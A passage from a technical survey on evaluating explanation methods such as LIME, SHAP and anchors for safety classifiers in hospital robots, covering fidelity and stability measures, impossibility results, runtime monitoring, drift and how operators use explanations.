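Infidelity, the measure proposed in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), takes the sizes of the attributions into account. For a random change $I$ to the input, it compares the drop in the score that the attributions $\phi$ imply with the drop that occurs:

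$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

In the three-input example, $I$ has a one for each feature that changes from true to false. If the attributions are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, clearing the view and slowing the robot should lower the score by 0.4. The real drop is 0.8, so the squared error is 0.16.

The result depends on which changes the test tries and how often:

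| Changes tried | LIME, equal weights | Shapley values | LIME, narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination equally often | **0.040** | 0.053 | 0.080 |
| One feature at a time | 0.040 | 0.036 | **0** |
| All three half the time, otherwise one or two | 0.043 | **0.036** | 0.053 |

Lower infidelity is better, and each attribution scores best under one of the perturbations. Similar results can occur beyond this example. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of perturbation. A published infidelity figure therefore means little unless the perturbations are reported with it.

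For a safety classifier, the sensible perturbations are changes an operator could make, such as slowing the robot by various amounts while the person stays in place. Infidelity measures whether the attributions predict how those changes would affect the score.

### Stability under small changes

Operators would lose patience with a display whose reasons changed every time the robot moved a centimetre. The usual measure of this is a local Lipschitz estimate, which looks for the nearby input $x'$ where the explanation $e$ changes most for the distance moved:

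$$L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

Stability is often reported alongside faithfulness, but it is a different property. An explanation that always gives "person near" a weight of 1 has a perfect $L$ of 0, whatever the classifier does. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change, and a stability measure penalizes it for changing. In the three-input example, if the view clears, slowing the robot becomes enough to end the alarm, and the Shapley value for speed rises from 0.133 to 0.4.

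In tests on small photographs, He and colleagues found that LIME and anchors were both stable but relatively unfaithful. However, according to *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, the right amount of smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness.

A system can also use these measures to choose between methods. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs LIME, SHAP and anchors on each case, picks one of the three explanations by its measured quality, and has a language model put it into words for a particular kind of user. The paper tests the methods on 100 cases from each of two medical data sets. Lower scores are better throughout, and infidelity is undefined for anchors because a rule has no weights.

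| | Infidelity, heart disease | $L$, heart disease | Infidelity, thyroid cancer | $L$, thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.65 |
| SHAP | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.23 | 1.97 |
| Anchors | – | 0.88 | – | 1.49 |

Corrales and colleagues conclude that LIME has the best balance of fidelity and robustness. On the thyroid data, LIME did have the lowest infidelity, but anchors were more stable. On the heart data, LIME's lead in infidelity is small compared with the variation between cases (standard deviation about 0.4). They don't specify which perturbations they used to calculate infidelity. Comparing $L$ across methods is also doubtful, because halving all of a method's weights would halve its $L$ without improving the explanation.

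SHAP got the highest satisfaction ratings, 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5, despite having the worst stability. A language model filled in the questionnaire in place of people, so the ratings are not evidence about real users.

SHAP was the least stable method in this study but the most stable in every comparison by Chatterjee and colleagues, who merge the rankings from the same three methods. The two papers define stability differently. Chatterjee and colleagues explain the same case twice, once with the original training data as the explanation method's background and once with a slightly altered copy, and check whether the ranking changes. This study measures stability between neighbouring situations, which is what an operator watching a moving robot needs.

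### Consistency and sufficiency

A different approach works for explanations that name a property of the case, such as "a person is near". *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* defines two measures for them. With $f$ standing for the label instead of the score,

$$m^c(x) = \Pr\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\bigr], \qquad m^s(x) = \Pr\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\bigr]$$

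Consistency, $m^c$, is the share of cases with the same explanation that also have the same label. Sufficiency, $m^s$, is the share of cases with the property named in the explanation that also have the same label, including cases whose own explanation is different. For an anchor, sufficiency is the same as precision.

In the three-input example, the anchor "near" had a precision of 0.75, so its sufficiency is also 0.75. Suppose the software explains all three alarms with "near", and the one safe case with a person nearby with "slow with a clear view". Consistency is then 1, because cases with the same explanation always have the same label. But an operator who has learned from the alarms that "near" means "unsafe" would still be wrong about the safe case.

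To estimate either measure, an engineer samples $n$ cases. For each one, the engineer finds the other sampled cases that match its explanation and computes the share with the same label. A case without a match counts as zero. If $p(\pi)$ is how often the software gives explanation $\pi$, and $q(\pi)$ how often a case matches it, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most

$$\frac{4}{n} + \Bigl(\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)\,q(\pi)}\Bigr)^2$$

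The second term comes from explanations too rare to appear twice. With 64 equally common explanations, about 400 cases lower the bound to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. If some explanations may be rare, the paper's general guarantee keeps the error below $\epsilon$ with at least $\frac{12}{\epsilon}\log\frac{3}{\epsilon}$ cases per possible explanation, or about 438,000 cases in total for the same accuracy. With LIME in EASE, 400 explanations would take about two and a half minutes and 438,000 would take nearly two days.

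The number of samples needed in practice lies between these figures. In one experiment, each decision tree served as both classifier and explanation, so the correct value was 1. A tree with 64 leaves needed very few samples, but one with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 before the estimate reached even 0.9.

Estimates of consistency fail when no explanation repeats. In a test on film reviews, an "explanation" that highlighted every word had a true consistency of 1 but an estimated consistency of 0. Shapley values are also perfectly consistent in theory, because equal sets of values add up to equal scores, yet their estimated consistency on six data sets was between 0 and 0.03. Rounding the values to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95 for income data but left it at 0 for chess positions. The paper proves that, in general, no finite sample can determine consistency when every explanation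 is unique.

The perfect theoretical result for consistency is also weak evidence that an explanation matches the classifier, because a method that assigned the entire difference from the baseline to the alphabetically first feature would achieve the same result.

Like an anchor's precision, both measures depend on which cases the robot encounters. When the researchers split the income data into two populations with different shares of high earners, anchors were the most consistent method in one and SHAP in the other, so a hospital would have to repeat the test on its own missions.

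### Changing the classifier in a known way

All these tests compare an explanation with a classifier whose reasons nobody knows. He and colleagues instead give the classifier a reason. They add a small white square to the corner of some training images and label all of those images as one class, so the network gradually learns to predict that class whenever it sees the square. At several stages of training, they ask each explanation method for the most important 10% of pixels and measure how much of the square those pixels cover. If $P$ is the sequence of predicted probabilities for the class and $S$ the sequence of coverages, the result is their correlation:

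$$\rho(P,S) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(P,S)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_S}$$

In one example, a method based on the network's gradient, meaning how fast the score changes with each pixel, reached 0.98. LIME reached 0.61.

They call this a trend test and use two others. One keeps the trained network fixed and reveals the square in steps, from 10% to 100% of its area. The other uses no square and checks whether the important features stop changing as training converges. On small colour photographs, the best methods averaged correlations of 0.62 to 0.71 across the three tests. LIME and KernelSHAP became less faithful as the images became more complex, which He and colleagues attribute to sampling and to the simple surrogate.

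The inputs here resemble the training data, so the tests avoid the worst problem with deletion. Revealing the square in steps is the weakest of the three tests, because a method that only highlighted bright pixels would do well on it. Such a method would fail the first test, where the image stays the same and only the network changes.

Trend tests require control over training, so EASE's designers could run them, but a hospital that buys a finished classifier can't. The designers might train several copies of the classifier, each on data in which low battery charge means failure in a larger share of cases, and check whether the explanation's weight for battery charge grows with that share. This would test the explanation method on their kind of data, but it wouldn't confirm any particular explanation of the original classifier's predictions.

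### What happens when methods disagree

In practice, people often compare several explanation methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the sizes of the values could not be compared across methods, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

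Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\mathrm{FA} = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(a)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(b)|}{k}$$

Stricter versions also require the same position, the same sign or both. The remaining two compare the order of features that the user selects.

One study compared six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on data about re-arrests, credit, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the re-arrest data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some people. The methods tended to disagree more when there were more features or the classifier was more complex. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position.

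Feature agreement looked somewhat better on the re-arrest data, partly because the comparison used the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists share 71% of their features on average. EASE also has seven features, so an engineer comparing explanations there should use a smaller $k$ or the stricter measures.

Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either gave an arbitrary reason, such as a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

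#### A robot hand that drops things

The most relevant comparison for robots is by Alvanpour, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Post Hoc Explainable Methods for Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction*. They trained a single decision tree and a forest of 300 trees on nearly a million simulated grasps by a three-fingered hand. The 18 features were the effort and velocity of each of the nine finger joints. By the counts in the paper, the forest missed about a third of the failures and raised false alarms on 4% of the successful grasps.

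They explained the predictions with LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each tree and attributes each change in the average prediction to the feature tested at the branch where the change occurs. Like TreeSHAP, it needs access to the trees.

Alvanpour and colleagues compared the top three features from each method using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The median tau between TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter was 1 when the forest predicted failure and 0.3 when it predicted success. With three shared features, 0.3 means that one pair is in the opposite order. LIME's median tau with the other two methods ranged from moderately positive to negative.

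The two tree methods agreed less on the missed failures, where someone investigating a dropped object would most want a clear reason. They agreed just as little on correctly predicted successes, so disagreement between them does not indicate that the forest has made a mistake.

| Seconds per explanation | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 0.00001 | 0.00234 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.00024 | 0.07646 |
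| LIME | 3.33 | 4.67 |

For the forest, TreeInterpreter was 33 times as fast as TreeSHAP and about 2,000 times as fast as LIME. The paper's abstract gives 24 times for the first comparison, but that figure is for the single tree. Nearly five seconds is too long to wait for an explanation when a hand is about to close around an object.

The study measured the methods' agreement and speed, but neither shows whether an explanation matches the classifier. All three methods often identified the effort in the first joints of two fingers as important. This makes mechanical sense, but a sensible explanation can still misdescribe the classifier. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter may agree partly because both are computed from the same tree branches.

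The three-input classifier shows that TreeInterpreter's attributions depend on the order in which a tree tests its inputs. For a tree that tests $N$ first and then $F$, TreeInterpreter assigns 0.3 to $N$, 0.2 to $F$ and nothing to $O$. For a tree that tests $F$ first, it assigns 0.1 to $F$ and 0.4 to $N$. Both trees compute the same score for every combination of inputs, so their Shapley values are the same.

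#### Why agreement proves little

LIME with equal weights and Shapley values rank the three inputs in the same order with the same signs, so they agree perfectly by all six of Krishna and colleagues' measures. But both give speed a positive value, even though slowing the robot would not by itself turn off the alarm. Two methods that average over the same kinds of situations can mislead an operator in the same way. Disagreement also doesn't mean that one method is wrong, since explanations from a narrow and a wide kernel are correct answers to different questions.

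Designers can even train a classifier so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between methods as something to control during training. The resulting classifier might be simpler and easier to explain, but that would need a separate test because agreement was a training target.

Chatterjee and colleagues merge the rankings, which requires a reliable way to grade them. To grade faithfulness, they change one feature at a time to a baseline value and correlate the change in the classifier's score with the inverse of the feature's rank. In the three-input alarm, changing only speed or only occlusion has no effect, so under this test both look the same as a feature the classifier never uses. Their faithfulness results are also mixed. They tested five or ten cases per data set, and in the main comparison on one set of credit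 data, the merged ranking came last or tied for last.

### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Some failures don't depend on which measure or method an engineer picks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider attributions that are complete and linear. Complete attributions add up to the difference between the prediction's score and the average baseline score, as Shapley values do. Attributions are linear if, when the classifier's score is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

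An operator might want to use such an attribution to tell whether raising a feature would raise the score, or whether the score responds to that feature near its current value. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible classifiers, using the attribution to answer either question is not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

A classifier with one input is enough to see why. Suppose the recorded robot speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m/s, and the robot is now moving at 0.5 m/s. Here are three possible classifiers:

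| | Unsafe score up to 0.4 m/s | From 0.4 to 0.6 m/s | Above 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | rises steadily to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.7 | falls steadily to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.6 | stays at 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three have a present score and an average score of 0.6, so any complete method must give speed an attribution of 0 in each case. Slowing down would lower the first's score, raise the second's and leave the third's unchanged, but the operator can't tell from the attribution which one the robot has.

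The general proof works the same way. It leaves the classifier's behaviour near the present case alone and adjusts it elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value. For any rule that someone uses to draw conclusions from the attribution, the theorem then states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose a rule uses an attribution to decide whether the classifier's score falls as speed rises. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers "yes" when the score does fall, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "no" when the score doesn't, each measured on the classifier for which it is lowest. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution alone can achieve a better trade-off between the two than guessing does.

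The theorem assumes inputs that are continuous or take many values, so it doesn't cover the three yes-or-no features. It also assumes that the possible classifiers include piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do. The theorem as stated doesn't apply to boosted trees like EASE's, which produce steps instead of slopes, but the one-input example works just as well with steps.

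The guarantee concerns the worst classifier, so training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on five data tables and three image collections. They used each explanation method to judge whether the average score was higher when a feature rose by up to 10% of its range or when it fell by that much, and whether the score was especially sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradients, which use only the classifier's behaviour near the case, sometimes did much better on tables but not on images.

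SHAP was never meant to answer these questions, but people use it as if it were. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail on much simpler functions than this theorem needs. It proves that they fail even with only one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. Grouping helps with the three-input alarm too. If "fast or occluded" counts as one feature, the alarm needs both that feature and a person nearby, and each has a Shapley value of 0.4. The operator can then see that there are two conditions and that speed is only part of one of them.

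Direct queries avoid the theorem's limit because they look at the classifier near the present case. To find out whether the score responds to a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues sample values of that feature within a range $\delta$ and check whether any of them changes the score by more than $\epsilon$. If the score can't change faster than $L$ per unit, $n$ queries never raise a false alarm about an unused feature, and they detect a used one with probability

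$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For a speed range of 0.5 m/s, a score that changes by at most 2 per m/s and a threshold of 0.05, 22 queries detect the effect at least 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues give an example that takes roughly 20,000 queries, which EASE's classifier could answer in about 1.4 seconds. But this classifier's score changes in jumps, so no finite $L$ bounds its rate of change, and random queries could miss a narrow step. For a single feature like speed, trying every setting the operator can choose is safer.

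## Checking predictions and explanations while the robot is working

Engineers usually test explanations on stored cases, with hours to spare and a record of how each case ended. When a working robot raises an alarm, whoever has to act may have only seconds, and nobody knows the outcome yet. The response may also make it impossible to learn whether the alarm was correct. If the robot stops and nothing happens, the alarm may have been false, or the stop may have prevented an accident. The situation may also differ from anything in the training data, for example because a ward has started admitting frailer patients or the robot's battery has aged.

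### The order of events after an alarm

For a classifier like the one in the hospital system EASE, a workable sequence would be:

1. The robot takes a safe action that its designers chose in advance.
2. The software saves the exact input and checks whether it resembles the training data.
3. LIME computes the explanation. Its 5,000 queries take 0.36 seconds.
4. The software measures how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's scores on fresh perturbations nearby, and repeats the explanation twice to see whether the leading reasons stay the same. This brings the total to about 1.1 seconds.
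5. The display shows the explanation, marks it as unreliable or withholds it.
6. A reference check evaluates the saved input, and the operator and the engineers receive the result when it is ready.

The safe action comes first because a person walking at 2 m/s covers more than two metres in 1.1 seconds. For a robot arm, the safe action is usually to stop. In EASE, a predicted failure may mean that the mission is running out of time. Stopping would use up more of that time, so it might be better to keep the current speed and call a nurse. The certified safety functions stay active throughout.

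Researchers have tried parts of this sequence in simulation. *Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming* (Lestingi, Bersani and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaptEASE, the successor to EASE, in which the robot acts on a fast prediction and a model checker evaluates the action afterwards. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates on simulated vehicles a fallback mode for unfamiliar inputs. The fourth and fifth steps are design suggestions inferred from offline tests of explanations. Nobody has established how much error or instability should make a robot withhold its explanation.

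A failed explanation should never suppress the alarm. When an explanation is withheld, the display can instead show the results of what-if queries, such as the score at every speed setting, which need no surrogate model.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The simplest check compares each feature's value with its range in the training data. EASE's classifier learned from robot speeds between 30 and 100 cm/s, so at 130 cm/s both the prediction and the explanation may be unreliable. LIME would not reveal this, because it would put 130 in the same bin as 85.

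Values can also shift without leaving their ranges. SafeML, a family of monitoring methods, compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. In *Keep your Distance* (2022), the software collects enough live inputs and groups them by the label the classifier gave them. It then compares each feature's distribution with that feature's distribution in the trusted data. If the distance between them is below a set threshold, the system accepts the classifier's decisions. If it is too large, the system calls the operator. According to *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022), earlier tests found that this distance correlates with the classifier's performance.

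Arshadizadeh and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance $W$, which the LIME variant SMILE also uses, and turn it into a p-value with $B$ random resamples $X_b^*$:

$$p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\bigl[W(X_b^*, X_{\text{train}}) \ge W(\hat X, X_{\text{train}})\bigr]$$

Here $p$ is the share of resamples that lie at least as far from the training data as the live input $\hat X$ does. The vehicles in the study drive in a convoy and read speed-limit signs with a neural network. If $p$ is 0.01 or less in any of the image's three colour channels, the monitor marks the reading as unreliable. A Bayesian network, which combines uncertain evidence using conditional probabilities, uses that flag along with speed, spacing and sensor quality to select one of six states. These range from "fully safe" to a critical failure in which the vehicle falls back on a simpler form of cruise control. The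 study examines the possible safety benefit but not real-time performance.

If EASE's seven features are independent and each is tested separately with a limit of 0.01, about 7% of ordinary batches would trigger a warning. Testing features separately can also miss a new combination of common values, such as an unsteady patient beside a fast robot in a ward where unsteady patients have always had slow robots. A batch of 50 could also take days to fill, because EASE's features describe whole missions, whereas a camera supplies hundreds of inputs in seconds.

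Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, start from past failures instead. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The software keeps the $N$ states at which the person intervened and computes the distance $\alpha_i$ from each to its nearest neighbour among the others. For a tolerated miss rate $\epsilon$, it sorts these distances and takes the $k$-th smallest as its radius:

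$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil, \qquad r = \alpha_{(k)}$$

During operation, the robot raises an alert whenever its state comes within $r$ of a recorded failure. The chance that an unsafe run passes without any alert is at most $\epsilon$, whatever the distribution of failures. With 25 recorded failures and $\epsilon = 0.2$, $r$ is the 21st smallest distance. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 1% requires at least 99 recorded failures, which a reliable robot may take a long time to produce outside a simulator.

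In one simulation, a small drone flew among obstacles unknown to its controller and crashed in 52% of the recorded runs. With the warning system, which also factored in how close each state was to known safe states, the drone had no collisions in 50 test flights. The alert had to go off often because the controller was so poor.

This guarantee holds on average over repeated collections of data, and only if new failures arise in the same way as the recorded ones, so a changed controller or a different ward can invalidate it. It doesn't limit false alarms, and an alert counts as successful even if it comes only at the state where the person would have intervened. Whether such an alert leaves time to act depends on how early the person stopped the recorded runs.

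The conformal warning system can miss a new kind of failure that is far from every recorded one, but SafeML may still flag it as unlike the training data. A robot could run both, and the conformal system could show the operator the recorded failure most similar to the present state.

### When the explanation is right and the prediction is wrong

*Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a missed failure in the same hospital setting. A model predicts that a new speed and position for the robot will make the mission succeed, but the battery is too low, and the robot leaves the patient unattended.

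Suppose the predictor hardly uses battery charge in this part of its input space. LIME then gives speed a large weight and battery charge almost none. The surrogate fits well and repeated runs agree, so the explanation passes every check of faithfulness. An operator who reads the explanation to decide whether to believe the prediction sees that speed is a sensible reason, and may take the battery's small weight to mean that the battery is fine, when it means only that the predictor hardly used battery charge.

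Showing the actual charge next to its weight would help, since someone who sees "11.2 V, almost no influence" might notice the problem. The checks for unfamiliar inputs may not help, because a low charge can be well within the training range. In that case, only a reference check or a person with information the predictor lacks will catch the error before the battery runs out.

### Checking the robot's own corrections

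A robot can also act on its predictions without an operator. When AdaptEASE predicts a bad outcome, it searches for a change that balances the mission's performance against people's comfort. The robot makes the change at once, and the model checker evaluates it later.

Lestingi and colleagues optimised 1,000 mission configurations this way, and the model checker confirmed an improvement in 75% of them. An operator who hears that the robot has corrected a problem can therefore expect about one correction in four to lack support from the formal model. A confirmed improvement makes a mission more likely to succeed, but the mission may still fail too often.

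EASE's classifier agreed with the model checker on 95% of randomly drawn missions. The two figures measure different things, but we should expect a lower figure after a search, because optimisers and counterfactual searches both tend to select cases that the predictor gets wrong.

Negri, Nicolosi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Adaptation through Explanation-Driven White-Box Optimization*, guide the search with feature importance and partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as a feature varies. This takes less computation than searching the black box without explanations. However, these explanations are global, so they may guide the search in the wrong direction when a patient is unusual.

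#### Repairing the predictor with LIME

Benecchi and colleagues go a step further with VAI, which uses confirmed errors to retrain the predictor. Their predictor estimates the probability of mission success, and the requirement is a probability above 0.9. Besides most of EASE's features, it takes in others such as walking speeds, the permitted distance between robot and person, and the fatigue level at which the robot tells someone to rest. VAI works as follows:

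1. If the predicted probability is too low, an evolutionary search picks new values for the features the robot can control, and the robot adopts them.
2. In the background, the model checker estimates the probability of success with those values.
3. If the predictor expected the requirement to hold and the model checker finds that it doesn't, LIME explains the predictor's output at that point.
4. The software generates 50 new missions around the error. It varies features with large LIME weights widely and features with small weights narrowly.
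5. The model checker labels the new missions, and the software retrains the predictor on the old and new data together.

The robot keeps using the old predictor until the new one is ready.

To test this, Benecchi and colleagues trained a predictor on 500 missions and made 100 adaptation requests, each starting from a situation that violated the requirement. Half of the robot's changes failed to fix the violation. They then repaired the predictor and ran the same 100 requests again. For comparison, they also chose the 50 new missions at random from the neighbourhood, or by density estimation, which favours combinations of values that are common in the existing data. In a simpler version of the experiment, a second learned model, trained on 1,000 missions, replaced the model checker.

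| | Random | Density | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error reduction, model checker | 15.81% | 17.13% | 20.91% |
| Rise in success rate, model checker (points) | 10.0 | 10.33 | 11.33 |
| Mean error reduction, stand-in model | 7.65% | 8.70% | 9.43% |
| Rise in success rate, stand-in model (points) | 6.67 | 6.83 | 7.17 |
| Time to choose the missions | 0.001 s | 0.1 s | 1 s |

This indirectly tests whether LIME's weights carry information. If they were noise, using them to choose where to sample should work no better than sampling at random. LIME guidance had the best average every time, which is encouraging because the test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what makes a good explanation.

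Most of the improvement came from adding 50 correctly labelled missions near the error, regardless of how the software chose them. LIME guidance raised the success rate by only 1.33 percentage points more than random sampling did, or about one extra successful request in a hundred. With the stand-in model, the differences in error reduction were not statistically significant.

The effect sizes are also hard to interpret. Benecchi and colleagues report the Vargha–Delaney measure, which is the chance that a result from one method is larger than a result from another, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. For LIME against random sampling with the model checker, it is 0.38. They call this negligible, but the reverse comparison gives 0.62, which is "small" on the scale they adopt. The published table does not show whether the test compared improvements, as the paper states,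 or the errors that remained. If it compared improvements, LIME's was usually the smaller one, and a minority of large repairs must have raised its average. If it compared remaining errors, 0.38 means that LIME usually left the smaller error, which fits the averages.

A further comparison, with the LIME weights shuffled among the features, would have made the test stronger. LIME guidance changes both the direction and the shape of the sampled region, because it varies some features widely and others very little. If sampling with shuffled weights worked equally well, the gain would come from the region's uneven shape and not from the explanation.

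LIME guidance may even be unsuited to some errors. In the low-battery example, the predictor fails because it gives too little weight to battery charge. A faithful explanation also gives battery charge a small weight, so VAI varies it little, and the new missions provide little evidence about the feature behind the error. Reserving some of the 50 missions for random sampling would guard against this.

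VAI also misses cases where the predictor wrongly rates the original situation as safe, because it checks only the changes that the robot makes after predicting a violation. A hospital could catch some of these errors by sending a random sample of the "safe" predictions to the model checker too. Since Benecchi and colleagues repeated the same 100 requests, their results don't show how much the repair helps with new ones.

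#### How long a repair takes

LIME needs only a second, while the model checker took 16.45 seconds per mission on average, with a standard deviation of 14.61. This average is much lower than the 436 seconds in the original EASE tests, but the experiments used different computers and different versions of the mission, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for another hospital.

Checking one change takes 16.45 seconds, so a check can finish while the mission is still under way. A robot moving at 40 cm/s covers less than 7 m in that time. Labelling 50 new missions one after another takes almost 14 minutes, while the time limits in the experiment ranged from 250 to 700, presumably in seconds. Benecchi and colleagues suggest that an improved predictor could be ready during the mission that exposed the error. That would require running several checks in parallel. Otherwise, the improved predictor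 would be ready only in time for the next patient.

### Explanations that go out of date

A robot that retrains its predictor has to discard its old explanations. *ReasonX* (2026) shows this with two small decision trees trained on different halves of the same income data. For the same person, the trees produced different explanations, and some changes that would have altered the first tree's prediction did not fully work for the second. A nurse who has learned that a speed of 70 cm/s clears a certain alarm may find that it no longer does so after the predictor is updated.

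In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) used credit-card fraud data to measure how drift affects explanations. He trained an anomaly detector on the earliest 60% of the transactions and applied it to four later periods. The distributions of between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had changed, but he found no sign that the features' relationship to fraud had changed. To test an explanation, he replaced the five features it ranked most important with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed.

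Explanations from the old detector still identified features that mattered to detectors retrained on later data, but they were consistently less faithful than new explanations. The gap did not grow over time. Ozechi also warns that a list of reasons can stay stable while losing its connection to the detector's decisions. His explanation method works only for this kind of detector, and the size of the gap may differ for LIME or Shapley values. The practical advice to store each explanation with the model version that produced it, and to measure faithfulness again after each update, carries over easily.

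Drift can affect the reason given for an alarm much more than the alarm itself. In *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, Dória and Campos (2026) trained a system to predict failures caused by faults injected into Linux computers, using a public data set with 371 measurements taken every second. They trained it on recordings of heavy calculations, then tested it, without retraining, on recordings of two other kinds of work. It still detected 91 to 94% of the failures, with false alarms below 1%, but its diagnosis of the type of failure got much worse. When they left one type out of training, it never diagnosed that type correctly.

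This is not a test of faithfulness, because diagnosing what is wrong with the machine is different from identifying what moved the score, as an attribution does. But an operator needs both to choose a response, and months of reliable alarms would not reveal that the stated causes had become unreliable. Reliable warning signs appeared 38 to 215 seconds before a failure, depending on its type, so a reference check that is fast enough for one type may be too slow for another.

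### When the stated reason keeps changing

An alarm often lasts for many predictions in a row, and the software may compute a new explanation for each. Dória and Campos note that rapidly changing reasons can undermine an operator's trust. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a smoothness score based on the average change in attributions between consecutive moments, where 1 means a perfectly smooth sequence. Abrupt jumps with no corresponding event in the input suggest that the explanation is unreliable.

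Explanations should be able to change quickly when the input changes. In the three-input example, the Shapley value for speed rightly jumps from 0.133 to 0.4 when the view clears, because slowing the robot would then end the alarm. If the last five explanations were averaged to make the display steadier, the value would rise only to 0.19 at first, and the operator would learn late that slowing the robot would work.

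To separate real changes from noise, the software can explain the same saved input again with fresh perturbations. If the leading reason changes even though the input hasn't, the change is noise. For LIME with 5,000 perturbations, two weights that differ by less than about 0.06 could swap ranks by chance, so the display should present them as tied. Reusing the same perturbations each time would also stop the flicker, but it would hide the uncertainty without reducing it. The display should show both of the equally good anchors for the three-input alarm at once, because if it alternates between them, an operator may think that the situation is changing.

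Operators may also want to know when a reason began to apply. *DynSurvX* (2026), a method for medical predictions that change as new measurements arrive, limits the computation needed to answer this. It first uses Shapley values to find the features worth following over time, then works out when each of those features influenced the prediction. A hospital robot could use the same approach to report that a patient's fatigue began to count against the mission three minutes ago.

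It also helps to treat a run of alarms as one event. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) checks simulated robot arms against rules about sequences, for example that a grasp must stay stable until the robot releases the object. An ordinary monitor for such a rule stays in its failed state after the first violation, so it can't detect whether the grasp recovered or slipped again. The *SAFEMANIP* monitor records the violation and resets once a recovery condition holds, so it can count repeated violations and measure how long each lasted. It doesn't produce explanations, but a display could similarly give one explanation when a run of alarms starts and another only if the reasons really change.

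After an accident, investigators need the whole sequence of the robot's decisions. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, argues that LIME and SHAP explain each prediction alone and don't show how decisions are connected. He proposes that a robot save a timestamped record of every decision, with the sensor evidence, the alternatives it considered and the conditions under which it would have chosen differently. In one example, a robot stops for a worker 1.5 m away and records that it would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 m away. At ten decisions per second, these records take up 70 to 175 MB per hour.

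Temel reports that in 500 simulated decisions, 98.6% of the factors behind a decision could be traced to a sensor and 98.1% of decisions could be reconstructed. (He also counts 23 incomplete records, which would make the second figure 95.4%.) These results largely reflect the simulation's settings, which corrupted or cut off about 2 to 3% of the entries of each kind. The much lower figures for LIME and SHAP are estimates of what such methods can record, as he did not run either one. A robot could save LIME's output in the same log. For each alarm, the log would need the input, the model version, the perturbations and, once available, the result of the reference check.

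## What operators do with explanations

People working beside a robot may decide no better with a faithful explanation of every alarm than with the label alone. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations improve decisions.

### What counts as an improvement

Researchers measure at least five outcomes:

- satisfaction, meaning whether people like the explanation
- stated trust, meaning whether they say they trust the system
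- prediction, meaning whether they can tell what the classifier will do in a new case
- correct acceptance, meaning how often they follow advice that is right
- correct rejection, meaning how often they overrule advice that is wrong

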